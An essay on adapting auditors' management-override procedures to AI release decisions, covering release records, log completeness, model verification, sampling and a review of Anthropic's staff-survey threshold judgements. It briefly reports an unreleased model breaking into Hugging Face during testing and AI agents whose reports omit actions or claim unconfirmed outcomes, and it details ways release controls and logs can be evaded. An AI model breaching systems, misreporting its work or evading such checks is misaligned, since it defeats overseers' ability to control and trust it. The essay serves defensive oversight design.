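# Adapting financial-audit procedures for management override to AI release decisions

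## Management override in financial audits and in model releases

In a financial audit, an independent accounting firm gathers evidence and gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements are free of material misstatement, meaning mistakes or falsehoods large enough to matter to the people who rely on them. The statements report what the company earned, owns and owes. The company's managers prepare them and also run its internal controls, which are the approvals, reconciliations and access limits that should keep errors and false entries out of the books.

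Management override occurs when senior managers use their position to bypass a control that otherwise appears to work. Auditors must allow for it in every audit and carry out a fixed set of procedures to look for it.

Developers of advanced AI models now have internal controls over whether a model is safe enough to release. Senior managers are the people best placed to override these controls, as they are with financial controls. American auditors have had written procedures for management override since at least 2002, and some of that practice might help someone check a release decision. However, the profession designed these procedures for ledgers, and some of them depend on features that only ledgers have.

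### The two standards and their definitions of fraud

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues auditing standards for use in many countries. Its standard on fraud is ISA 240, and the current text is *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025). The revision applies to audits of financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for companies that use the calendar year, it will first apply to the audit of their 2027 accounts. In its summary of *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the board encourages countries to consider adopting it sooner. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies, and its *AS 2401* also covers fraud.

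The IAASB defines fraud as an intentional act by managers, board members, employees or outsiders, "involving the use of deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage". The PCAOB uses a narrower and more practical definition, an intentional act that results in a material misstatement in the statements under audit. Under both definitions, intent separates fraud from error. Neither board asks the auditor to decide whether anyone has broken the law. The PCAOB acknowledges that intent is often hard to establish, especially when a figure depends on judgement, because an unreasonable estimate may have been made honestly.

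A manager overrides a control in order to make a misstatement, and the fraud is the misstatement, not the override.

According to the PCAOB, three conditions are generally present when fraud occurs. Someone has an incentive or is under pressure, circumstances such as managers' ability to override controls provide an opportunity, and the people involved can rationalise what they do. Greater pressure makes fraud easier to rationalise, and the PCAOB warns that even otherwise honest people can commit fraud if the pressure is strong enough. Fraud need not involve a grand plan. A manager may tell himself that his interpretation of an accounting rule is merely aggressive, or that a misstatement is temporary and better results will soon correct it.

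Several of the PCAOB's examples of these conditions would apply to an AI developer as written. Its list of pressures includes rapid change in technology and the need to raise money for major research to stay competitive. Its list of opportunities includes domination of management by one person or a small group without compensating controls. Auditors use such factors to decide where to look harder, but the factors are not evidence of wrongdoing. Both boards acknowledge that rationalisation is the condition an auditor is least likely to observe.

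### Why auditors must test for override every time

Much audit work relies on controls. If a company requires two signatures on every large payment, an auditor who has tested that rule and found that it works can reasonably examine fewer payments. Management override undermines this reasoning because a control may work on everyone except senior management. A clerk who wants to post a false sale needs a supervisor's approval, but a finance director can tell the supervisor to approve it. The PCAOB therefore lets auditors test fewer ledger entries when controls are good, but still requires them to select specific entries and examine the support for them.

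Managers who direct other people can also make the evidence unreliable. The PCAOB describes how collusion may present the auditor with false evidence that controls have been working, or lead several employees to give the same misleading explanation of an odd result. Even an auditor who did everything properly might find this evidence persuasive. Auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained as experts in doing so. For reasons like these, the IAASB accepts that an auditor is more likely to miss fraud by managers than by other employees, and it asks for "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute.

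Both boards respond by requiring auditors to test for override, rather than letting them decide whether to. Under paragraph 40 of ISA 240, the auditor must treat override as a fraud risk to the statements as a whole, "irrespective" of how serious the auditor thinks the risk is. Paragraph 47 requires the auditor to perform the procedures in every audit, again irrespective of that judgment, and then to consider whether others are needed. Paragraph .57 of the PCAOB's AS 2401 requires the procedures because managers are in a unique position to override controls and can do so in unpredictable ways. Under paragraph .13, auditors must keep the possibility of fraud in mind whatever their past experience with the company and whatever they believe about its managers' honesty.

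The rule that auditors must test for management override even when they suspect nothing probably matters more for AI releases than any single procedure does. If testing depended on suspicion, an auditor would first have to judge the managers' honesty, largely from what the managers said and showed. The auditor would also have a strong reason not to order a test, because ordering it would amount to an accusation, which a compulsory test does not. For AI, the rule would mean checking releases routinely, even when everyone trusts the developer's leaders, rather than waiting for a leak or a resignation.

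The PCAOB notes three techniques that managers have used to override controls, and each of the required procedures is aimed at one of them.

- Managers can record fictitious journal entries, which are dated records in the company's ledger that move amounts between accounts. The auditor selects entries, along with other adjustments made to the reported figures without a formal entry, and checks whether they were appropriate.
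- Managers can bias an accounting estimate, a reported amount that rests on their judgement because nobody can measure it exactly, such as the share of customers' debts that will go unpaid. The auditor compares earlier estimates with what later happened and considers whether the differences suggest a lean in one direction.
- Managers can use a significant unusual transaction, meaning a large deal outside the normal course of business or one that is odd in its timing, size or nature, to make results look better than they are. The auditor finds out what business purpose the deal had, if any, and judges whether its real purpose was to mislead.

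The IAASB's list of techniques is longer, and two of its additions are clearly relevant to companies that run their approvals through software: altering reports that would have drawn attention to improper activity, and exploiting weak controls over a computer system's event logs.

### How a developer decides to release a model

A release decision is the decision to make a model available to users, to a partner or widely inside the company. No common procedure governs it the way accounting rules govern a set of accounts. Many large developers have instead published a safety framework, which sets out the risks they test for and what must be in place before release. The evaluation group METR compared twelve of these in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards), and nine state conditions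 under which the company would halt a deployment. All twelve include some arrangement for accountability, though these differ a good deal.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its second version of April 2025, sets out the sequence in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

1. Evaluations. Staff put the model through automated tests with score levels fixed in advance, and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. They test a version that almost never refuses a request, with the best available tools, so as to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.
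2. A threshold judgement. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. The scores inform the answer without settling it: OpenAI describes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group can ask for deeper work first, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies.
3. Advice on safeguards. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the protections and the risk that would remain. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections insufficient and propose others.
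4. An executive decision. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final choice to release or not and accepts whatever risk remains.
5. Board oversight. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

The second step is closer to an accounting estimate than to a measurement. People weigh incomplete evidence, and their conclusion determines what the company has to do next. For example, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, the higher of its two thresholds and one that none of its models had reached before. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's framework then required safeguards even for use by its own staff. (A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model.) OpenAI introduced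 alignment evaluations that could block the model from broader internal use as a coding agent, and paused workloads that did not comply with the new safeguards. Such an evaluation is a release gate, a review or approval that a model must pass before release.

The opportunity for override arises in steps three to five. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the advisory group as a group of internal safety leaders. Under the framework, company leadership appoints the group's chair and, for one-year terms, its members. The board committee has more distance from management. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. But according to the same announcement, company leadership will brief the committee on the safety evaluations for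 major releases. The committee would therefore learn about a release, at least in part, from the executives whose decision it might have to question. Company boards have always had this difficulty with financial results, which is one reason they have outside auditors.

These arrangements may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written separately to meet Californian and European law, adds a documented justification for accepting a model's risks, but refers readers to the older framework for who decides.

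### Rejecting advice and evading review

An executive who releases a model against the safety group's advice has not necessarily overridden any controls. Under OpenAI's framework, the group makes recommendations and the leadership decides. The leadership may even decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". A chief executive who reads a recommendation to wait, disagrees and releases the model is using authority that the process grants. Even if the decision were terrible, an auditor looking for override would have nothing to report, provided that the record showed the advice and the board could see it.

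Override in a release decision means evading the process or misleading the people in it. A manager might have an unfavourable test run left out of the Capabilities Report, or tell the board that the advisory group was satisfied when it was not. Describing a new model as a small update can keep it out of review. OpenAI gives the advisory group the final word on whether a doubtful case falls under the framework, but the group can only rule on cases that someone brings to it. Deception, which is central to the IAASB's definition of fraud, usually distinguishes these acts from open disagreement. An honest misjudgement of a model's abilities is neither override nor fraud, even if it leads to great harm.

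Override is harder to distinguish from legitimate discretion where the rules are loose. If the chief executive may lawfully skip the advisory group, skipping it is not evasion, but giving a false account of what happened would be. The more discretion a developer's framework gives its leaders, the fewer controls there are for them to override. A clean result from an override test would then be easy to obtain and would be little evidence that the release was safe. The right to reject advice does not extend to safeguards that the framework makes compulsory. An executive who orders staff to launch without one has overridden a control, even if the order is written and open to everyone.

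An invented developer, Pellworth, illustrates the distinction. Its only release gate is a numbered form. Before a model goes to users, to a partner or widely inside the company, the form must include the model's score on a fixed set of hacking tests, the written advice of a three-person review group, and the chief executive's signature. Models that score 60 or more out of 100 must have extra safeguards. Except in small technical trials, the deployment software will not run a model for anyone outside the development team unless an engineer enters a form number. The board's safety committee receives copies of all the forms every quarter and can order a model's withdrawal.

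Pellworth's new model scores 64. Engineers install the required safeguards, but the review group finds them weak and advises a six-week delay. The chief executive writes on the form that a competitor's model already offers the same abilities, signs the form, and releases the model that afternoon. This is a rejection of advice, which the committee will read about at the end of the quarter.

The chief executive could have reached the same launch date by other routes. An engineer, on instruction, could have entered the form number of last year's model and labeled the new one a minor update. The head of testing could have repeated the tests with fewer attempts at each task until the score came out at 57, and put only that score on the form. Or the company could have opened the model to 40,000 employees of a large customer and classed the arrangement as a small technical trial. All three are override.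 A committee member who checked the forms against the software would find nothing wrong in the first two cases, because every model in service would still have a form number, and would have no form to check in the third.

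## Evidence from records: journal entries and release records

A committee member who checks Pellworth's forms against its deployment software does a small part of what auditors do with a ledger. Managers who evade a control usually leave the paperwork looking normal, so an auditor starts with every entry in the ledger, including entries with no supporting document, and looks for the few that do not belong.

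### How auditors test journal entries

The PCAOB describes the procedure in paragraphs .58 to .62 of AS 2401. The international version is in paragraphs 48 and 49 of the IAASB's ISA 240, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025).

The auditor first learns who can start a journal entry, who must approve it, and whether it exists on paper or only in software. Standard entries, such as those for monthly sales, recur and generally pass through the company's controls. Nonstandard entries, such as the write-down of a failing asset, may not, so the PCAOB tells auditors to consider giving them more attention. The IAASB warns that a manager can change even the amounts that software posts automatically, and that the change may leave little or no visible evidence.

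Next, the auditor asks the people who process entries whether they know of anything inappropriate or unusual. A clerk who has posted the same kind of entry for years may spot an odd one long before an outsider.

The auditor then needs a completeness test, which checks that no records have been left out. If a finance department supplies 80,000 entries and holds back the twelve false ones, careful testing of the 80,000 will not find them. ISA 240 makes the completeness test a separate requirement, but AS 2401 does not list it among its four steps for journal entries. The IAASB is particularly concerned about "top-side" adjustments, which managers make directly to the reported figures.

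The auditor then selects entries to examine. Both boards direct attention to the end of the reporting period, when fraudulent entries are most common, and ask the auditor to consider whether to test the rest of the year as well. The IAASB suggests looking at entries made by people with administrator access or by employees who have left or changed jobs, and at year-end entries that reverse automatically.

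For each selected entry, the auditor examines the contracts, invoices and other supporting documents. The auditor checks what business reason the entry had and whether it reflects what really happened, which a signature alone cannot establish.

### What would take the place of journal entries

No auditing standard defines an equivalent set of records for an AI developer, so any list is a proposal. A reasonable starting point is the release record, which is any logged item that shows a model, safeguard or threshold being changed, approved or put into service. Four kinds of release record seem necessary.

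- Promotions to production, which move a model onto the systems that serve users, partners or the company's own staff.
- Changes to safeguards and thresholds, including temporary ones.
- Evaluation runs, including re-runs and runs whose results nobody reported.
- Approvals, along with any waivers that excuse a model from a requirement.

Unreported evaluation runs matter in cases like Pellworth's, where the head of testing repeated the hacking tests until the score fell from 64 to 57. An auditor who saw only the form would see the passing score, but would need every run to see the failing score and the several attempts under easier conditions that came before it.

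Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose the closest published design in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. It is a single chronological record of technical events, such as a completed deployment or a changed serving configuration, and human decisions, such as an approval or a risk waiver. The record lists each decision's owner, its rationale and the identifiers of the model and deployment it covers, so a reader can check whether a change came before or after its approval. They built a small open-source version to show that developers could add such a trail with modest effort, but they did not test whether it would expose a dishonest manager.

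In Ojewale and colleagues' motivating example, an invented bank's chatbot gives a customer unsuitable mortgage advice. Investigators need to know which version was live and who approved it, but the researchers note that companies often scatter this information across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. An auditor of AI releases would probably have the same problem, and could spend longer assembling the population of release records than testing it.

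Ojewale and colleagues also suggest that a high-risk profile could require an approval event before any completed deployment, which would make a release gate partly automatic. But somebody has to maintain the rule, and a manager who can have it switched off for an hour can override the gate, so the audit population should also include changes to the rule.

The first step of journal-entry testing needs little change for AI releases. An auditor would ask who can put a model into service, who can change a safeguard, and what happens in an emergency. The IAASB already tells financial auditors to consider controls that separate access to live systems and controls over shared accounts. Its examples of circumstances that may indicate fraud include switched-off audit logs and a company's inability to produce evidence that it tested its program changes, both of which apply here unchanged.

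Getting enough access may be harder. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) place release gates and override controls under governance-level audits, which rely mainly on interviews, documents and walkthroughs. They regard technical information as less critical for these audits, though essential for verifying that logs are complete. This division does not work well for override, because an auditor with only governance documents can test the approvals that exist, but the suspicious release may be one that has no approval. Gomez and colleagues accept that governance audits need support from evidence about the underlying systems, and they give deployment without the required safety sign-offs as a reason for an unscheduled review.

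### Five warning signs and their counterparts

Paragraph .61 of AS 2401 lists five characteristics that inappropriate entries often have. The second column below gives a proposed adaptation of each, and the third gives an innocent explanation an auditor should expect to hear.

| Sign in a ledger | Possible sign in release records | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The entry goes to an unrelated, unusual or seldom-used account | The model reaches users by a rarely used route, such as an emergency procedure or a "technical trial" | The company had a real emergency or ran a real trial |
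| Someone who does not normally make entries made it | An unusual approver signed off, or a senior manager made the change personally | The usual approver was on leave |
| Someone recorded it at the end of the period, or after closing, with little or no explanation | Someone changed a threshold or safeguard just before launch, or after the review closed, and left the reason blank | Engineers fixed a late fault in a hurry |
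| It has no account number | The release has no review ticket, or the ticket does not identify the model | Staff opened the ticket afterwards, or the ticketing system failed |
| It contains round numbers or a consistent ending number | Scores fall just below a threshold, or separate evaluation runs give identical results | The model really is near the threshold, or the test is coarse |

Some of the signs work better than others in release records. A missing ticket is probably the strongest, because a developer with a release gate has already decided that every release should have a ticket. An unusual approver is nearly as easy to find if the company has a stable list of usual approvers, but at a young company that reorganises every few months, half the approvers may be new.

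Round numbers are the weakest of the warning signs borrowed from journal-entry testing. In a ledger, they can suggest that somebody chose a figure instead of calculating it. In release records, a round threshold is not suspicious, because developers choose their thresholds, and many tests have so few questions that identical scores are common. A score of 57 against an upper limit of 60 would deserve attention only alongside other evidence, such as three earlier runs that scored above 60.

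A company closes its books on a known date, and the pressure to misstate builds as that date approaches. An AI release has no accounting period, but it often has an announced launch date, and the days between the reviewers' sign-off and the launch are the closest equivalent to a period end. An auditor should examine records from those days first, but should also test some from the rest of the year, because thresholds and safeguards can change long after a launch.

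### Edits after the reviewers have signed

The PCAOB requires auditors to test other adjustments as well as journal entries, including entries "posted directly to financial statement drafts". A manager who posts entries this way can publish false accounts while leaving the ledger correct.

A risk report offers the same opportunity. Suppose three reviewers sign a report that calls a model's safeguards "adequate for a limited release", and someone then deletes "for a limited release" before sending the report to the board. Nobody has altered an evaluation result, changed a threshold or forged a signature, so every item in the release log is accurate. But the board has read a version of the report that the reviewers did not sign.

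Testing for this takes little work. The auditor obtains the signed report directly from the reviewers, compares it line by line with the version that the decision-maker and the board received, and asks for the reason behind each difference. Most differences will be corrections of spelling or layout, but changes to a score, a conclusion or a stated condition need a new sign-off. Comparing the signed report with the published system card would be less conclusive, since developers may have good security reasons to remove details before publication.

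### Completeness without double entry

A ledger is unusually helpful to an auditor checking that no records are missing. In double-entry bookkeeping, every entry affects two or more accounts, and its total debits must equal its total credits. When a company pays a supplier £500, its cash falls by £500 and so does the amount it owes. A list with one line missing will therefore not balance.

The auditor can also add every entry on the list to an account's opening balance and compare the result with the closing balance. If cash opened at £100,000, the listed entries add £40,000, and the company reports £155,000, then £15,000 of entries or other adjustments are missing from the list. Because double entry records each transaction in at least two accounts, a manager who wants to hide a false entry must also make a second account look right, and a bank or customer may be able to confirm that account.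 Double entry cannot reveal a debt that nobody records, because the books still balance without it.

Release records don't have debits and credits that must balance, so someone could delete the records of both an approval and a deployment without throwing off any total.

An auditor could still carry the settings forward in a similar way, starting with a list of the models, safeguards and thresholds in service on 1 January. The auditor would apply every logged change up to 31 March and compare the result with what is running on that day. Any difference means that someone made a change without logging it. The comparison would miss an unlogged change that was later reversed, such as a safety filter switched off for one weekend, just as an entry and its reversal may not show in a closing balance. Unannounced snapshots during the quarter would help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and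 colleagues, 2026) goes further and recommends continuous automated monitoring for configuration changes.

The best substitute for double entry is probably to match two records that different people control, such as release approvals and serving logs. Serving logs come from the computers that run a model and can record which model answered requests, when, and with what settings. The auditor looks for an approval for each model in the logs, because a model without one may have bypassed review. The auditor also checks that each approved model appears in the logs. If one is missing, the launch may have been abandoned or the log may be incomplete.

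### Why tamper-evident logs are not enough

Developers can use a hash chain, a well-established technique, to make a log hard to alter unnoticed. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so a later edit breaks the chain unless someone recalculates every code after it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that secure audit logs predate current AI systems and that logging can support oversight without satisfying an oversight duty by itself.

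A hash chain protects only the entries written to a log, so it can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of an invented firm whose AI agent sends emails. The agent's log is signed and chained, and it passes every check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four.

Zhao also proves the general point, and the argument applies to releases. Two companies could have identical logs even if every release at the first had an approval and the team at the second made one extra release without approval and left it out of the log. An auditor who reads only the team's log cannot tell the companies apart, so no method of reading it can justify concluding that every release had an approval. Signatures do not help, because the team can sign an incomplete log.

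The proof also implies that an auditor of releases will find it much easier to establish a single override than to give a clean opinion. One authenticated release is enough to show that the claim is false if a complete approval record contains no approval for it. To show that the claim is true, the auditor needs an independent record that would have revealed any exception.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running AI agents and found that in all of them, only the software driving the agent wrote the record. The best AI examiner of such records noticed only half of the researchers' alterations. According to Zhao, a hash chain over that kind of record flagged none of 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. These experiments tested records of agents' work rather than release records,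 but in both cases the party under audit writes the evidence.

For management override, the second writer must be more independent than the mail gateway in Zhao's example, which counts as independent because another team runs it. A chief executive has authority over both teams, so a better second record would come from outside the company, perhaps from a cloud provider's bills for computing power or a large customer's logs. Neither would give a full account of safeguards and thresholds, but a bill for serving a model to 40,000 people would be hard to reconcile with Pellworth's "small technical trial".

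Records can also go missing by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested a ledger with several processes writing to it at once. The ledger silently lost 9.66% of records with two writers and 31.32% with eight. Missing records show that a control does not work, but an auditor needs more evidence before concluding that someone overrode it.

### Matching the running model to the approved one

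Because Pellworth's engineer entered a genuine form number, the auditor needs to identify the model itself.

Inside the company, the simplest tool is a checksum, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if the file changes. Ojewale and colleagues include model checksums among the details to log. If Pellworth's form contained the approved model's checksum, the new model's checksum would not match it. The approval should also cover the settings and safeguards, since the same model can behave very differently without them. For agents, Zhao similarly requires the record to show that a person approved the particular action, including details such as the recipient, and a general confirmation is not enough.

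A checksum is useful only if the auditor can trust the computer that reports it. Someone outside the company can instead check how the model behaves. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a protocol in which a verifier collects many short answers from a trusted copy of a model, puts the same questions to the service under test, and accepts that the service is running that model if the two distributions of answers are close enough.

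These methods are useful but far from conclusive. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports a median power of 77.4% for one such comparison, which used about ten answers to each question. This means that in the median case it detected a real difference about three times in four. The comparison requires a reference copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Outsiders testing a closed model can only compare the service with its own past answers.

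Changes in settings are harder to detect. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) asked models to write random sequences of two words and measured how the results fell short of randomness. They tested 237 configurations of 25 models, varying the standing instructions, the randomness setting and, in some cases, whether someone had disabled the model's learned refusals. With 32 queries, the method identified the right configuration 77% of the time. When a tenth of the configurations were new to it, it flagged only 41% of the new ones, and only 23% of its flags were correct. The method therefore performs worst on configurations that nobody has submitted for approval, which an override may well produce. It also assumes that the company is not trying to fool the test.

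Stronger proof requires the developer's cooperation. A verifier can replay a model's output on a trusted copy and compare the internal calculations, but according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a malicious provider could write arbitrary text and calculate matching fingerprints afterwards. Cryptographic proofs would be more convincing, but according to the same paper they take hundreds to thousands of seconds for each token (a word or part of a word), which is far too slow for an ordinary service. For now, an auditor would do better to rely on checksums taken under supervision, with outside tests as a cross-check.

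### A worked example of selection

Suppose an auditor examines one quarter at a developer much larger than Pellworth. Serving and configuration logs show 1,240 changes. The auditor matches 1,190 of them to tickets, leaving 50 unmatched.

The auditor should examine all 50. Perhaps 30 are automatic returns to an earlier version, and 15 are emergency repairs for which staff opened tickets late or under the wrong identifier. For the other five, the records may have been lost or someone may have evaded review. The 50 are only 4% of the changes, and a badly designed ledger can easily lose that many records on its own. Their number therefore proves little, and the auditor should focus on what each change did and who made it.

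The 1,190 changes with tickets are too many to examine closely, and some of those tickets may be false. Assume that three of them hide an override. If the auditor picks 25 at random, the chance of missing all three is

(1,165 × 1,164 × 1,163) ÷ (1,190 × 1,189 × 1,188) ≈ 0.94.

The sample therefore has only about a 6% chance of including at least one override. To raise the chance to 95%, the auditor would have to examine about 750 tickets. Random sampling works well for estimating how often a common error occurs, but poorly for finding a handful of deliberate acts.

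Suppose the warning signs flag 60 of the 1,190 changes, including two of the three overrides. A random sample of 25 from those 60 would take the same amount of work and include at least one override about 66% of the time. If only one override were among the 60, the chance would be about 42%. Examining all 60 would find every override among them.

The improvement depends entirely on how well the signs identify false records. No developer has published data on what false release records look like, so the first auditors would be guessing. A manager who knows the signs can also avoid them by using the normal approver, writing a plausible reason and acting two weeks before launch. The IAASB requires auditors to include an element of unpredictability in their choice of procedures. Auditors of releases could do this by adding a few randomly chosen tickets and changing the signs from one audit to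 the next.

For each selected ticket, the auditor would check that the approval came before the change, that the approver had the authority to give it, and that the approval covers the model and settings that went into service. The auditor would also examine the raw evaluation results rather than rely on a summary.

This is particularly important if an AI agent wrote the ticket. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with logs of their actions in 5,115 sessions. On average, the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Some omission was inevitable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But about a third of the claims concerned outcomes, such as "all tests pass", which are hard to confirm from an action log. An auditor should check an agent's report as they would a manager's explanation.

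### What records cannot show

Records may omit some of the most important facts about a release. A test that nobody ran leaves no result. An auditor can notice its absence if the developer's safety framework requires the test. But if the framework leaves the choice to staff, and the head of testing avoids the hardest tests because the chief executive wants good news, a complete set of records will still look normal.

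The record of an approval also does not show what the approver understood, as Zhao notes. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes the related point that a bare log of actions does not show whether a human could have intervened in an AI system's action, because it does not record whether anyone had the authority and enough time to act. Ojewale and colleagues accept that their audit trails establish the order of events but not that one caused another.

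Financial auditors have a similar problem with side agreements. A written contract may look ordinary while the parties have privately agreed to different terms, and the PCAOB acknowledges that an auditor may never discover this. The equivalent in a release is an oral instruction. If Pellworth's chief executive told the engineer to reuse last year's form number, a checksum could expose the false entry, but the log would show the engineer's name and nothing that led to the chief executive.

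## Evidence from outcomes: accounting estimates and pre-release risk judgements

An oral instruction leaves no entry in a log, but it may still affect a company's figures. If a finance director tells staff every year to be optimistic about customers' unpaid debts, the company will keep losing more on those debts than it estimated. An auditor who compares several years of estimates with results can notice this pattern without finding the instruction. A developer's finding that a model falls below a capability threshold is also an estimate, and later testing or use sometimes shows that such a finding was wrong.

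### How auditors look for bias in estimates

The main tool is the retrospective review. Under paragraph .64 of AS 2401, the auditor compares the previous year's estimates that carry a fraud risk with the actual results, "if any", and considers whether managers' assumptions suggest a bias. The purpose is to inform the current year's audit. If managers expected 2% of debts to go unpaid last year and 3% did, the auditor has a reason to question them closely when they propose 2% again.

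One wrong estimate proves little, because a large customer may have gone bankrupt without warning. An earlier version of *ISA 540*, the international standard on estimates, states that a gap between an estimate and its outcome is not necessarily a misstatement. The PCAOB and the IAASB both add that the review should not call into question the auditor's earlier judgements if they were appropriate given the information available at the time. Without this protection, an auditor who accepted last year's 2% estimate would have a reason not to examine its outcome too closely.

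The direction of the errors matters more. If they mostly fall in the same direction, the PCAOB requires the auditor to evaluate whether the circumstances behind the bias create a risk of fraud. The PCAOB gives the example of a sign that managers may order adjustments to reach an earnings target. Under paragraphs 50 and 51 of ISA 240, the auditor considers what the retrospective review found and then re-evaluates the current estimates "taken as a whole".

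Auditors need this last step because most estimates have a range of reasonable values. According to the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, a figure inside the range is ordinarily not a misstatement, even if the evidence best supports a different figure. Suppose a company has to estimate three future costs:

- Unpaid debts, where the reasonable range is £2.0 million to £3.0 million, the best-supported figure is £2.5 million, and managers choose £2.1 million.
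- Repairs under warranty, where the range is £4.0 million to £6.0 million, the best-supported figure is £5.0 million, and managers choose £4.2 million.
- A lawsuit, where the range is £1.0 million to £3.0 million, the best-supported figure is £2.0 million, and managers choose £1.1 million.

An auditor who assessed the three estimates separately would accept each one. Together they raise profit by £2.1 million, and all three are near the low-cost end of their ranges. An archived PCAOB standard on estimates directed auditors to consider whether differences like these, each reasonable on its own, indicate a possible bias.

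Auditors can also look for bias without waiting for an outcome, by examining how managers arrived at a figure. The IAASB's indicators of bias include changing a method or assumption when no new information or circumstances explain the change, and inappropriately adjusting the output of a financial model.

### What a developer estimates before a release

Developers make at least three kinds of judgement that resemble accounting estimates.

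- **Capability.** The developer finds that a model falls below a threshold. Later testers with better tools may get more out of it.
- **Help to an attacker.** The developer estimates how much the model would add to what someone could do without it, often through a trial in which one group has the model and another has only the internet. A later trial or a real attack may show a larger effect.
- **Strength of safeguards.** The developer claims that its protections stop most misuse. Outsiders may then find a way round them.

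Managers who want to launch a model have a reason to understate its capability and the help it gives, and to overstate its safeguards. But a company may also exaggerate a model's capability to impress investors. The IAASB describes a similar two-way bias in financial reporting, where managers overstate or understate provisions to smooth earnings over several years.

Yes-or-no findings are hard to review for bias. A finding that a model is below a threshold can be wrong only by understating the danger, so a developer that issues ten such findings and gets three wrong will have understated the danger three times, however honest it is. To detect bias, an auditor needs numerical estimates, which can be too high or too low, but most published judgements are not numerical.

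### Staff surveys and the AI-research threshold

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published detailed accounts of the difficult judgement of whether a new model had crossed the AI research threshold in its safety framework. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the framework said a model would cross this threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

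Anthropic had previously ruled out this threshold with automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not do the whole job. It could confidently rule the threshold out if a model scored below 0.6 on one set of tasks, but Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic therefore described the decision as "also informed by" a staff survey, along with general impressions of the model. Three months later, in the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reported that the model had saturated most of the automated tests and that the determination "rests primarily" on a survey of 16 people. Anthropic ran a similar survey for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model whose card it published in April 2026.

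| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of the company's coding tool | 16, including people in general research and maintenance roles | 18 |
| First answers | None thought the model had crossed the threshold; two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | 11 thought replacement unlikely within three months, 3 thought it likely, and 2 thought it already possible | 1 thought the model was already a replacement, and 4 gave a 50% chance within three months |
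| Rule for ruling the threshold out | Under half say the model can replace a junior researcher, and the median boost to productivity is below threefold | None set in advance | None given |
| Follow-up | None described | With the five who had not answered "unlikely" | None |

An auditor would question the Opus 4.6 column. Between two releases, Anthropic dropped its numerical rule, surveyed a different kind of staff, and followed up only with those whose answers suggested danger. After the follow-up, it reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

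Anthropic's reasons were that heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate, and that several of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been forecasting a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. This is plausible, but some of the eleven may also have misread the question, and nobody went back to them to check.

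The changes probably did not affect the result. Under the rule from the Opus 4.5 survey, the first answers would still have ruled out the threshold, because only five of 16 respondents thought replacement was likely or already possible, and the median reported productivity gain was 100%. Anthropic also had little to gain, because it had already promised to write risk reports to the higher standard for every model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Removing the reward for a convenient answer is a good control against bias, perhaps better than reviewing the answer afterwards.

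METR had access to the survey questions and to summaries of the follow-up conversations when it examined the same evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in the survey:

- The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50%", so an answer of "unlikely" could mean anything from no chance to nearly even odds.
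- The survey's title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide on the next safety level. The key question sat in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.
- Staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, although METR had no reason to think that the pressure was strong in this case.
- One of the five never directly answered that the chance was below 50%, so the claim that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold was inaccurate.

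METR also doubted that staff could judge the matter well, given its own experiments on how developers perceive AI's effect on their work. It further objected that AI could greatly accelerate research without completely replacing a researcher, for example by running all the experiments while humans chose the direction.

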